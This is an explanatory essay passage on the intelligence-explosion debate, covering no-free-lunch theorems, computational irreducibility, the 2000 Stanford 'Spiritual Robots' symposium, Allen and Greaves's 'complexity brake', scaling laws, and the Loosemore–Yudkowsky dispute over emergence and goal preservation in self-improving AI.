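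A small example shows why. Three closed boxes may each contain a coin, which allows eight arrangements, and a player may open two boxes. One player opens boxes 1 and 2. Another opens box 1 and, if it is empty, box 3. Each finds a coin in six of the eight arrangements, though only the first player succeeds when the only coin is in box 2, and only the second when it is in box 3. No other strategy does better, because any two boxes are both empty in exactly two arrangements.

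The general proof extends this one step at a time. Among the possible problems that match the values a method has already found, every value is equally common at every untried solution, so it makes no difference which solution the method tries next. A climber that always heads uphill does no better on average than one that always heads downhill.

The no free lunch theorems depend on averaging over all problems, almost all of which are noise. If there are 1,000 possible solutions and each is either good or bad, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ problems. Fewer than one in a thousand has a description at least eleven bits shorter than a complete list of its 1,000 values. The rest have almost no pattern for a clever search method to use.

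Wolpert and Macready anticipated the objection that real problems are not like this. They answered that the objection would not justify anyone's favourite method, because real problems might just as easily suit it badly as suit it well. Anyone defending a method has to say which problems are likely and why the method fits them. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains that a method's expected performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it is applied to, and he denies that the theorems favour treating all problems as equally likely.

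Mathematicians later worked out when the theorem applies. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that when all problems in a set are equally likely, all methods perform equally well only if every shuffling of a problem's values among its solutions gives another problem in the set. Practical problems rarely meet this condition. In planning a delivery route, for example, similar routes usually have similar lengths, and shuffling the lengths would destroy that pattern. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that when solutions are real numbers rather than items in a finite list, no such theorems hold except in a few extreme cases.

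One of the 1995 results is more directly relevant to self-improvement. It concerns a program that has tried two search methods on part of the same problem and must decide which one to continue with. Averaged over all methods that could have produced the results so far, choosing the method with the better results works no better than choosing the one with the worse results. Self-improving software often makes a similar choice when it tests several versions of itself and keeps the best. Good test scores justify this choice only if there is some reason to expect that what worked before will work again.

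Wolpert and Macready did not apply any of this to an intelligence explosion. They discussed genetic algorithms, search programs modelled on evolution, and warned that nature's achievements do not prove that natural selection is an effective search method, since nobody has seen the alternatives. Wolpert also proved similar theorems for machine learning. The best-known use of the theorem against an explosion is by the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that since no method beats chance on all problems, intelligence is always specialised for particular ones, and an AI cannot become better at everything.

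This conclusion does not follow. A method can be much better than people at every problem people care about and still satisfy the theorem by doing worse on noise. The theorem does not determine how broad a useful method can be, because that depends on how much structure real problems share. Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* argues that the standard conjectures of complexity theory, the study of how much work a computation needs, restrict search programs much more than no free lunch does.

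Kauffman thought evolution had helped to create the structure it relies on. He made this argument in *Prolegomenon to a General Biology* (2000), the first chapter of his book *Investigations*. Kurzweil's website republished the chapter in February 2001. Kauffman accepted the theorem and asked why mutation and selection nevertheless work so well. He answered that organisms move into ways of living that their search methods can master, while a way of living that evolution couldn't explore would stay empty. If Kauffman is right, evolution's success is weaker evidence than it seems of how easy problems are in general. An AI might likewise do best on problems it can search and leave others unsolved.

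### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram proposed a limit that applies to prediction as well as search. In the 1980s he studied rows of cells that are alive or dead and change according to simple rules. Under Rule 90, a cell is alive at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is alive now. If the first row has one live cell, a formula gives any later row without computing the rows in between. After 1,024 steps, only two cells are alive, each 1,024 places from the original cell.

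Rule 30 is almost as simple. A cell is alive at the next step if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is alive, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is alive. The middle column of the resulting pattern looks random, and Wolfram found no formula for it. He called a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its result with much less work than carrying out every step. Irreducibility is hard to prove for a particular process. When Wolfram offered prizes in 2019 for answers to questions about Rule 30, one question was whether a shortcut exists.

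Kauffman had made a similar point in *Prolegomenon to a General Biology*. He wrote that for most computer programs, no description of the output is shorter than the one produced by running the program. He used this to argue that no general law could cover every physical system that exchanges energy with its surroundings, and did not mention AI.

Wolfram went further in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. His "principle of computational equivalence" holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple can carry out equally sophisticated computations. The principle is a conjecture, but it has some support. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that another simple rule, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. He presented the proof at the Santa Fe Institute in 1998.

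Wolfram applied his ideas to intelligence himself, unlike Kauffman or Macready. He concluded that there is no sharp line between an intelligent mind and other complex processes, such as the weather. In 2024 he argued that AI will not be able to solve science in general, because it can't find shortcuts through irreducible processes where none exist.

Equivalence is a weak objection to Good's argument because it ignores speed. A machine could be ultraintelligent without computing anything that a person with unlimited time and paper could not. Two programs can both sort a billion names, but one that compares every pair needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 3 × 10¹⁰ and finishes some 17 million times sooner.

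Irreducibility is a more serious limit. A program that redesigns itself can't always foresee what the new version will do, so it may have to run it to find out. This rules out a machine that works out a perfect successor purely by thinking. But people face the same limit, and a faster computer runs through the same steps sooner. Designers can also prefer systems whose behaviour they can predict, as engineers do when they build a bridge from well-understood parts.

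Wolfram's own recent experiments suggest that irreducible behaviour does not make search hopeless. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* starts with a rule under which every pattern dies at once. A program randomly changes one outcome of the rule and keeps the change if the pattern lives at least as long as before but not forever. This procedure usually finds rules that produce elaborate, long-lived patterns, even though nobody could have predicted the patterns from the rules.

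### Blind search and guided search

Yudkowsky answered arguments from evolution by arguing that intelligence, unlike evolution, does not search blindly. In a 2007 post called "Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)", he used standard formulas from population genetics to show how slow natural selection is. A new mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population. If it does spread, it takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000, or more than 15,000 years for humans. Evolution also has no foresight, so each change has to raise fitness by itself. An engineer can work out that three changes will help together and make them all at once, as the climber stuck at 000 needs to do.

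In 2008 Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but people can learn to build both, even though the human brain did not evolve for either task. He took this as evidence that very different problems share much of their structure. When Chollet raised the no free lunch theorem nine years later, Yudkowsky again answered that the real world is highly ordered and that a mind needs to do well only there.

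Yudkowsky also agreed with Wolpert on the philosophical core of the theorem, that learning requires assumptions about the world. In a July 2008 post, he imagined creatures who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep using a rule that always fails, they answer: "Because it's never worked for us before!" Wolpert gives a similar example of a scientist who picks whichever learning method did worst on held-out data. No theorem shows that this scientist will lose, but almost nobody would follow the example. Yudkowsky further claimed that a few broad assumptions are enough to learn a great deal, which is an empirical claim rather than a mathematical one.

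The NK model partly supports him. If each part depends on its K nearest neighbours along a line or ring, a method that uses this structure can find the best design in a number of steps roughly proportional to 2ᴷ·N, as Altenberg reports. For 100 parts and K = 5, that is a few thousand steps to search 10³⁰ designs. A climber that only compares the quality of designs gets stuck on one of many peaks. But if the K other parts are scattered at random, finding the best design is NP-complete for K of 2 or more. A fast method for every such landscape would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and no one knows whether one exists. A climber makes about equally good progress on both kinds of landscape, so how rugged a landscape seems to a blind searcher is a poor guide to how hard it is for an intelligent one.

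A designer may also be able to change the landscape. In 1994 Altenberg ran an experiment in which a program built designs gene by gene, keeping a new gene only if it improved the whole. As quality rose, the genes it kept tended to affect fewer functions, and the resulting peaks were far higher than on ordinary NK landscapes with the same interactions. Software engineers do something similar when they divide code into modules, so that a change to one is unlikely to break the others.

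Not all complexity scientists thought of adaptation as blind. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) explain that for John Holland, adaptive systems build internal models of their surroundings and use them to predict what will happen. Even evolution, in his account, relied on structure by combining sets of traits that had already proved useful. The disagreement with Yudkowsky was therefore mostly about the limits of such models rather than their usefulness.

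### Training neural networks

Deep learning offers a test of both sides. A network's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. A blind climber would have to change them one at a time to see which changes help. Training instead uses calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, which takes roughly as much computation as running the network three times. It then adjusts all the parameters together. Yudkowsky was right that a searcher that uses structure can be enormously faster.

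The landscape also turned out to be much smoother than a random one. On a fully random NK landscape with 175 billion parts, a climb would end after about 26 steps, but GPT-3 kept improving for nearly 100,000 steps. In 2018 two research groups found that separately trained networks, which had looked like isolated low points on the error landscape, are often connected by paths of low error. A very large number of dimensions offers many ways around an obstacle, but as the 26-step climb shows, this helps only if nearby settings give similar results.

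A 2016 experiment separates finding a good solution from having it work elsewhere. Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues trained networks to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten categories, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. The networks still learned all the training labels, even though the labels followed no pattern. On new photographs, networks trained on correct labels were right more than 85% of the time, while those trained on random labels did no better than chance. The no free lunch theorems for learning would lead one to expect the failure with random labels, and the success with correct ones shows how much structure real photographs have.

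The breadth of current models is good evidence that this structure extends across many fields. The same trained model can translate, write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems, including on problems not in its training data. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, note that any method that beats others on a set of tests must do worse on average over all problems outside the set. This is true of these models too, but the problems they do worse on are nearly all noise, so nobody notices. Chollet's version of the argument has held up badly.

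The prediction of diminishing returns has held up better. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in training computation, the same kind of curve that McNerney and colleagues derived. The exponent was about 0.05, so halving the error would take about a million times as much computation. This figure exaggerates how hard it is to make models more useful, because part of the error comes from text that nobody could predict, and a small drop in error can bring a large gain in ability. Even so, each further improvement took more computation than the last, despite guided search on a smooth landscape.

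Calculus also guides only part of AI research. It adjusts a network's parameters, but people and AI agents still have to choose the network's design, data and training method. Many of these choices interact, and testing one properly can require an expensive training run. Researchers, human or artificial, search mainly by using what they have learned from earlier systems. That knowledge makes them much better than McNerney's random inventor, but it is probably least reliable for designs that differ most from anything they have tried.

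## Whether faster computers suffice without a theory of intelligence

Researchers search better when they know more, so a forecast of AI depends partly on how much they must know before faster computers are enough. Kurzweil, Moravec and John Holland argued about this at Stanford University on 1 April 2000. Kurzweil and Moravec expected growing computing power to bring human-level AI within a few decades. Holland thought people understood intelligence too poorly for that, and that faster computers would not make up for that lack of understanding.

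### The Stanford symposium

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised the meeting and called it "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* explains that Kurzweil and Moravec had each published a book in 1999 predicting that computers would overtake people in the coming century. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an audience member's account, describes an overflow crowd of 700 to 800.

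Hofstadter had invited nobody who thought that intelligence requires a biological brain, according to Mike Linksvayer, who described the afternoon to the Extropians' list three days later. The speakers therefore disagreed mainly about how soon machines would match people. Holland had spent his career on programs that learn and evolve, so his doubts did not come from hostility to the idea. He made his case at Stanford and in a chapter of *The Next Fifty Years* (2002), a collection of forecasts by scientists:

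- Software had not kept up with Moore's law.
- Hard problems grow so quickly with size that they swallow the gains from faster hardware. His example was the board game Go, which is much harder for a computer than chess.
- Long-range forecasts fail unless a strong theory supports them. In the chapter he warned that with complex adaptive systems "prediction is fraught with hazard".

At Stanford he compared machine intelligence with fusion power. Governments had spent five decades and billions of dollars on fusion, and everyone could see how useful it would be, but he thought progress had been slow because the theory was not good enough.

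Kurzweil told the audience that something like Moore's law applied to software too. Linksvayer was eager to hear why, but when Holland asked, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools.

### Brittle software

Many programmers shared Holland's view of software. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, got a laugh at the symposium by saying that the size of operating systems followed Moore's law while their function stayed the same. Yudkowsky explained to a reader of the Extropians' list that the joke meant Windows would need twice the memory, disk space and processing power every eighteen months to do the same things.

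Five months later, Jaron Lanier turned the complaint into an argument against the Singularity in *One Half a Manifesto*, which Edge published in September 2000. He called conventional software brittle because it "breaks before it bends". One wrong instruction can stop a whole program, and the larger a program grows, the more old code programmers have to work around. He added that problems grow along with computers. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed an hour to index its files. His new laptop was faster in every way but needed all night because it held so many more files. If a computer becomes 100 times as fast but holds 100 times as much data, a task whose work grows with the square of the data takes 100 times as long.

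Before machines can design their own successors, somebody has to write the program that starts the process, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could. Some of his colleagues hoped that a neural network would grow until it had a flash of insight and rewrote its own operating system. Lanier replied that in every known system, the parts that change quickly cannot change much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

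In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied to Holland and Lanier with an estimate that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the speed per dollar of processors doubled every year. Teams of three or four people at his companies achieved in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years before. If "a few months" means three, that is a fourteenfold saving in labour, or a doubling every six and a half years, which fits his estimate. His figures also support most of Holland's point, because over thirty years hardware would improve a billionfold and programmers' productivity only 32-fold.

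Besides productivity, another measure of software is how much less computation a better program needs for the same task. The mathematician Martin Grötschel gave the example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Few problems have improved this much. In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT compared more than a hundred families of algorithms and found that, on problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% had improved at least as much as hardware. About half of all the families had hardly improved.

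Holland and Lanier were therefore wrong to treat slow progress as a general property of software, but right that software does not improve automatically with Moore's law. AI turned out to be one of the areas where software improves quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computation language models need for the same performance falls almost threefold each year, which is much faster than chips improve.

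Lanier's rule about fast and slow change has held up worse. Training alters billions of parameters in a few months, and depending on the data, the same training program can produce a network that translates or one that writes software. Trained networks are also much less brittle than ordinary code. Engineers routinely round each parameter to one of sixteen values to save memory, and the model usually works almost as well.

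### Chess and Go

Suppose a program picks its move by considering every possible sequence of moves. If a player has b legal moves to choose from, looking d moves ahead means examining b^d positions, so a computer that can examine C positions looks ahead

d = log C / log b

moves. When C grows exponentially, d grows only in a straight line. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250.

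| | Chess | Go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions to examine for six moves ahead | 1.8 billion | 240 trillion |
| Doublings of speed needed for one more move | 5 | 8 |
| Extra moves from a computer 1,000 times as fast | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Clever pruning can roughly double the depth in both games, but depth still grows linearly. Go is also harder because nobody had found a rule for judging positions comparable to counting the pieces on each side, which works fairly well in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur Go player, gave one of the best Go programs a handicap of 29 stones and still won.

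In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its designers had trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself, and a second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo searched only the moves that the first network rated highly and used the second to help evaluate the resulting positions. In its first match against a professional, in October 2015, two months after Holland's death, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its match against Kasparov.

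His arithmetic was correct. If computers became 1,000 times as fast between 2000 and 2016, that alone would have let the old kind of program search little more than one move further ahead. AlphaGo avoided this limit with a better method, though training it took far more computing power than researchers had in 2000. Search still mattered. DeepMind rated the 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. With a gap that size, the version without search should win less than one game in 200,000 against the version with it.

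These networks did not require a theory of how people play Go, but nobody knew quite what they had learned, so nobody knew where they would fail. They turned out to have a different form of the brittleness Lanier had described. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far above the human level. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat it easily. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a good amateur player, learned one of its tricks, surrounding a group of stones slowly while distracting the opponent elsewhere. He then won 14 of 15 games against a program like KataGo without a computer's help.

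### Koza's brain second

Linksvayer recalled a talk at Stanford by John Koza, who had invented a method of evolving whole computer programs. Koza said he had often tried to evolve a program that copied some tiny piece of human thought or perception, equivalent to perhaps one second of brain activity. Each attempt took about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary PC. Linksvayer was unsure of the details, so the figure is only rough.

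Thirty years contain about a billion seconds. If each second required 10¹⁵ operations, evolving a program with an adult's abilities would take 10²⁴ operations. A PC performing a billion operations a second would need about 30 million years. This estimate is crude because the skills people use in one second mostly help them in the next, but it explains why Koza saw a huge barrier.

The Extropians had two answers. Billy Brown pointed out that someone was already building a machine for about $100 million that could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and he thought AI researchers could have such power for $1 million about a decade later. In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first computer to reach that speed on the standard test. Robert Bradbury gave the more important answer, that a program has to learn something only once and then anyone can copy it. Kurzweil had made the same point at the symposium,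 using his speech recognition software as the example. Bradbury added that the materials in a brain are worth a few dollars and that the expensive part is the long training.

Copying an intelligent program takes little computation, but developers still need enough computing power to produce the first one. They now have it. Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for training Grok 4 is about 500 times the total for Koza's thirty years, and xAI can run as many copies of the trained model as its chips allow. Koza's barrier was real in 2000, but more computing power could remove it. Koza (2010) observed that the results of evolved programs had become more intricate roughly in step with Moore's law, and predicted that this would continue.

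Someone at the symposium asked whether people who learned in the next hundred years how to make an intelligent machine could run it on a computer from 2000. Kurzweil and Moravec seemed to think they couldn't. Linksvayer thought it might not fit into the memory, but didn't see why it couldn't run very slowly.

A rough calculation supports both sides, because the computers of 2000 could have run a capable language model but could not have trained it. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, has about 33 billion parameters and takes up some 16 gigabytes when compressed. A large PC hard disk in 2000 could have held several copies. The PC would have had to read the whole file to produce each word, which would have taken about ten minutes, so it could have written a short paragraph in a day. Training the model took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have taken the same PC more than 200 million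 years.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves responded to Kurzweil's forecast that the Singularity would come in 2045 by turning Holland's complaint into an argument about brain science. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning.

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
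3. Brain science would have to speed up enormously to provide a detailed understanding by 2045. This is unlikely because each thing scientists learn about the brain reveals further complexity.
4. Copying a brain also requires scientists to know how its parts behave.
5. Building an equivalent from scratch is unlikely too, because AI research is slow and irregular and meets the same growing complexity.

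They called the effect in step 3 the "complexity brake". According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they illustrated step 4 by writing that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. Research on a small worm supports their argument better than the bird example does. Biologists published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later they still could not reproduce its behaviour from the diagram.

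Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution had "precisely shaped" every structure in the brain, in a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied that the genome is too small to hold so much detail, an argument he had already made to Lanier in 2001. The genome holds about 800 million bytes. In 2001 he estimated that only 23 million remain after removing repetition, and in 2011 he put the figure at 50 million. Describing all the connections in an adult brain would take about a million times as much information as the genome holds. The genes must therefore contain a fairly short recipe for growing a brain that organises itself and learns.

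This is a good reason to think that an intelligent system can start from a simple design, but the design could still take a long time to find, because there are 2^184,000,000 possible files of 23 million bytes. A genome also works only inside a living cell, which supplies much that the genes do not specify.

Kurzweil expected brain research to narrow the search. He pointed to Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing and used the models to help speech recognition software pick out one voice among others. In 2001 Kurzweil thought scientists would have detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and the software for human-level AI would arrive around 2030. Brain science is far behind that schedule. The first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons, and a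 human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

Allen and Greaves were right about brain science, but AI did not have to wait for it. Cannon (2011) had objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can build a mind without understanding it. He was thinking mainly of brain scans, but the objection turned out to apply to step 5 instead. Neuroscience had inspired the first artificial neurons in the 1940s, but the designers of large language models trained networks to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, without copying the brain's regions or waiting for an explanation of human thought.

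The starting design was as simple as Kurzweil had suggested. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program for training small language models, has about 600 lines of code, although it relies on large software libraries. Anyone with enough chips can use it to reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Nearly everything the model can do comes from the training data rather than the code.

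Allen and Greaves's forecast runs to 2045, and today's models are still worse than people at some kinds of work, so the forecast has not strictly failed. But the argument behind step 5 has failed. AI Impacts pointed out that Allen and Greaves had offered no measurement of how fast AI was improving or how far it had to go.

### Whether scaling laws are the theory Holland wanted

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton concluded from seventy years of work in the field that general methods able to use more computing power usually beat methods with human knowledge built in. Kurzweil and Moravec had argued something close to this at Stanford. Although researchers did not need a theory of intelligence, they still needed good ideas about learning to make use of more computing power. In 2020, OpenAI researchers measured how language models improve with size, and compared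 the transformer, a design from 2017, with the LSTM, a design from the 1990s. The LSTM stopped benefiting from additional context after about a hundred words, while the transformer kept improving over the whole passage.

The same 2020 measurements produced the power law linking prediction error to training computation, along with similar formulas for model size and the amount of training data. These scaling laws come closer than anything else to the theory Holland asked for, because developers can forecast with them. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it accurately predicted the model's final error from much smaller models, some trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

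However, researchers got these formulas by fitting curves to training runs, and such curves can be wrong outside the conditions of those runs. The 2020 formulas implied that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. It trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Training each model took about the same amount of computation, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

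Holland's comparison with fusion is useful because engineers in both AI and fusion have used scaling laws in place of a theory they lacked. Physicists have understood the fusion reaction since the 1930s, but they have much more trouble predicting how turbulence lets heat escape from the hot gas. The designers of ITER, the large experimental reactor under construction in France, therefore relied partly on a scaling law, a formula fitted to results from smaller reactors. AI developers learned faster because they could test a small model in hours, whereas a new reactor takes years to build.

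The part of Holland's case that still holds is mostly about forecasting. Kurzweil's date of about 2030 for the software now looks quite good, and he reached it without a strong theory, so Holland's rule has exceptions. But Kurzweil was mostly wrong about how the software would be developed, since he expected it to come mainly from models of the brain. Other enthusiasts had been predicting human-level AI for decades and had been wrong. In *Will science fix it for 'us'?*, a review of the book containing Holland's chapter, the physicist Anderson (2003) praised Lanier for stressing that record of over-optimism.

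Scaling laws also predict the wrong quantity for many purposes, because they forecast a model's prediction error rather than its abilities. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers correctly every time, although nobody had trained it specifically to do arithmetic. A version with 13 billion parameters, about a thirteenth of the size, managed two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time. The curve for prediction error was smooth across both models and did not indicate this difference. Forecasting an intelligence explosion also requires knowing how much better an AI becomes at research when its prediction error falls, which the curve does not show.

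## Whether a mind can be designed or only grown

Many researchers at and around the Santa Fe Institute had long expected intelligence to appear from many simple parts without a plan for the whole, much as GPT-3's arithmetic did. If they were right, people might be able to grow a mind without knowing how to design one. This matters for Good's argument, in which each machine has to design its successor.

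### Intelligence from simple parts

One of Langton's examples was a flock of simulated birds that the programmer Craig Reynolds made in 1986. Each bird followed three rules: keep some distance from its neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. The flock split around obstacles and re-formed on the other side, although no rule mentioned a flock. Langton hoped the same approach would eventually produce intelligence. A programmer who tried to write down a whole mind's behaviour would have to foresee every situation it might meet.

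Holland made a similar case in his 1998 book *Emergence*. He relied heavily on a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. The program scored positions by adding up simple features, such as the number of pieces on each side. It adjusted the weight of each feature as it played, and eventually it could beat Samuel.

Programs modelled on evolution, for which Holland and Danny Hillis both had high hopes, had produced less. In *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, a paper written in Holland's honour, Toffoli (2000) concluded that these programs had played only a modest role as design tools in science and engineering. Samuel's program was also partly designed, since he chose the features and it learned only how much each one mattered.

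### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist with no post at the institute, drew the strongest conclusion from its work. He argued for it on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded, and then in a 2007 paper.

1. Systems of many interacting parts that adapt often show regular overall behaviour that nobody can derive mathematically from the rules for the parts.
2. A general intelligence has to learn from its surroundings and form its own concepts, so it will almost certainly be such a system.
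3. Researchers therefore cannot start from the behaviour they want and work out which parts would produce it.
4. Most AI research assumes that they can. Good reasoning looks like logic or probability theory, so researchers build logic or probability theory into the parts.
5. They should instead build a large number of different systems and find out by experiment how the parts affect the whole.

In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) illustrated step 1 with Conway's Game of Life. He was sure that no function takes the game's rules and returns the glider and all the other regular patterns. He has some support from computer science, since patterns in Life can imitate any computer and so no general method can tell whether an arbitrary pattern will ever die out.

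But people have designed a great deal in the Game of Life. Richard Guy noticed the glider in 1969 while following a pattern step by step. In 1970 Bill Gosper's group at MIT found a "gun" that fires a new glider every 30 steps, and in 2000 Paul Rendell built a working Turing machine, a simple kind of computer, out of guns and similar parts. People found the basic parts by experiment and then designed things with them. A gap between the lowest level and the overall behaviour does not rule out design if there are reliable parts at a level in between.

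Step 4 was aimed at Yudkowsky, who based his thinking about AI on Bayesian probability theory, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, argued that a mind with both Bayesian parts and Bayesian overall behaviour would be a freak, because everything going on at Santa Fe suggested that a system's overall behaviour differs from that of its parts. He compared Yudkowsky to the astronomers who followed Ptolemy, who could match almost any planetary path by adding more circles, even though planets do not move that way.

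Yudkowsky had already answered that he used probability theory to measure how well a mind works, as an engineer measures the lift of a wing, and that knowing how to measure lift is different from knowing how to build an aeroplane. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not rule out Loosemore's method, since an engineer who can measure lift but cannot calculate it has to test many wings.

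Language models support Loosemore on this point. Their parts multiply and add numbers, and nothing in those parts resembles the reasoning the whole model can do. In 2008 Loosemore also suggested that a working mind might depend on a few mechanisms that make no sense to its designers. Something like this happened in 2020, when Noam Shazeer of Google tested variants of one component of the transformer and found several that worked better. He offered no explanation and credited their success to "divine benevolence". Many large language models now use one of these variants.

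Step 3 has held up less well. Training starts from the overall behaviour developers want, such as accurate prediction of text, and works back to the parts. Calculus can guide the training because a neural network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, although nobody derives those parameters on paper. The rules of Life allow no small changes, so Life is a poor guide to what developers can do with networks.

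### Whether "emergence" explains anything

Yudkowsky thought many people who called intelligence emergent had explained nothing. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), he compared the idea to phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. He argued that the usual definition of emergence, taken literally, covers everything larger than a quark. He didn't object to saying that one thing emerges from another if the claim came with a specific model of the second. Chemistry, for example, arises from interactions between atoms, and physicists can say exactly how.

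He suggested deleting the word "emergent" to see whether anything is lost. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", which supports the same predictions. He called emergence "the junk food of curiosity" because people find it satisfying but learn nothing from it.

Many readers replied that the word "emergent" is informative because it rules out other explanations. In an experiment that Japanese physicists published in 2008, for example, 22 drivers drove round a 230-metre circular track, all trying to keep to the same speed. A jam soon formed and moved backwards around the ring, although nothing had blocked the road. Someone who calls such a jam emergent predicts that there is no accident at the front of it and that a tow truck will not help.

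When Langton called intelligence emergent, he rejected the top-down rules of traditional AI. But the term did not specify which simple parts to use, how many were needed or how they should learn, and Yudkowsky was right that an engineer needs to know those things.

His essay does not answer Loosemore, who used "emergence" to describe behaviour that resists derivation, not to explain it. Loosemore's conclusion was about how to do research.

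### Guarantees and self-redesign

Yudkowsky and Loosemore agreed on more than their tone suggested. Yudkowsky conceded that trying to build an AI without understanding it was not completely futile, since some technology does get built that way. But because he wanted an AI that would stay friendly to people, he had "utterly abjured and renounced" blind exploration and intended to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it.

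Self-improvement gave him a strong reason for this. An AI that rewrites itself many times has to preserve its goals every time. If each rewrite preserves them with probability p, and nobody repairs a failure, the chance that the original goals survive n rewrites is pⁿ.

| Chance that one rewrite preserves the goals | After 100 rewrites | After 1,000 rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
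| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Testing alone can hardly establish such high reliability, because a developer would need thousands of trials to notice a failure rate of one in a thousand. A proof could, at least for properties that somebody has managed to define. Loosemore considered absolute guarantees impossible for any complex system and called the search for them a waste of time, though he allowed that there might be other signs that an AI was friendly. The table also assumes that nobody checks the AI between rewrites. If people can find and undo most failures, the rewrites don't need to be nearly as reliable.

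Loosemore's argument seems to cast doubt on a seed AI as well. If nobody can work out how a change to the parts will affect a mind, a mind cannot work it out for itself either. Yet Loosemore expected an intelligence explosion. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), which he wrote with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, sets one absolute requirement for an explosion, that an AI become smart enough to understand its own design. It defines the explosion as a rise from human level to something like 100 or 1,000 times that level. At the upper end, a thousand years of new science might arrive in one year.

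They answered the complexity objection by pointing out that the AI "could always leave the software alone" and build faster hardware. Signals in the brain pass about once every millisecond, and they thought a thousandfold speed-up was a conservative estimate for electronics. Developers could also copy a trained AI. Neither faster hardware nor copying requires predicting how a redesigned mind would behave.

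This is a good answer to the narrow question of whether opaque software would prevent an explosion. It also changes what the explosion consists of, since most of the gain comes from more and faster thinking of the same quality, whereas Good imagined better and better designs. Loosemore and Goertzel were also more confident than their premises justified. They called the explosion a complex interaction in which the smallest overlooked factor might be decisive, and warned against firm conclusions. They then concluded that the step from human-level AI to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt".

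An AI can also redesign itself by experiment, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, without being able to work out the results in advance. Loosemore's argument therefore implies that self-redesign would be slower and less predictable, but does not rule it out.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

Douglas Hofstadter, who organised the Stanford symposium in 2000, had believed for decades that thought emerges from simple parts. His 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* includes a dialogue about an ant colony that can hold a conversation although none of its ants can. He also predicted in the book that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, which Deep Blue disproved in 1997.

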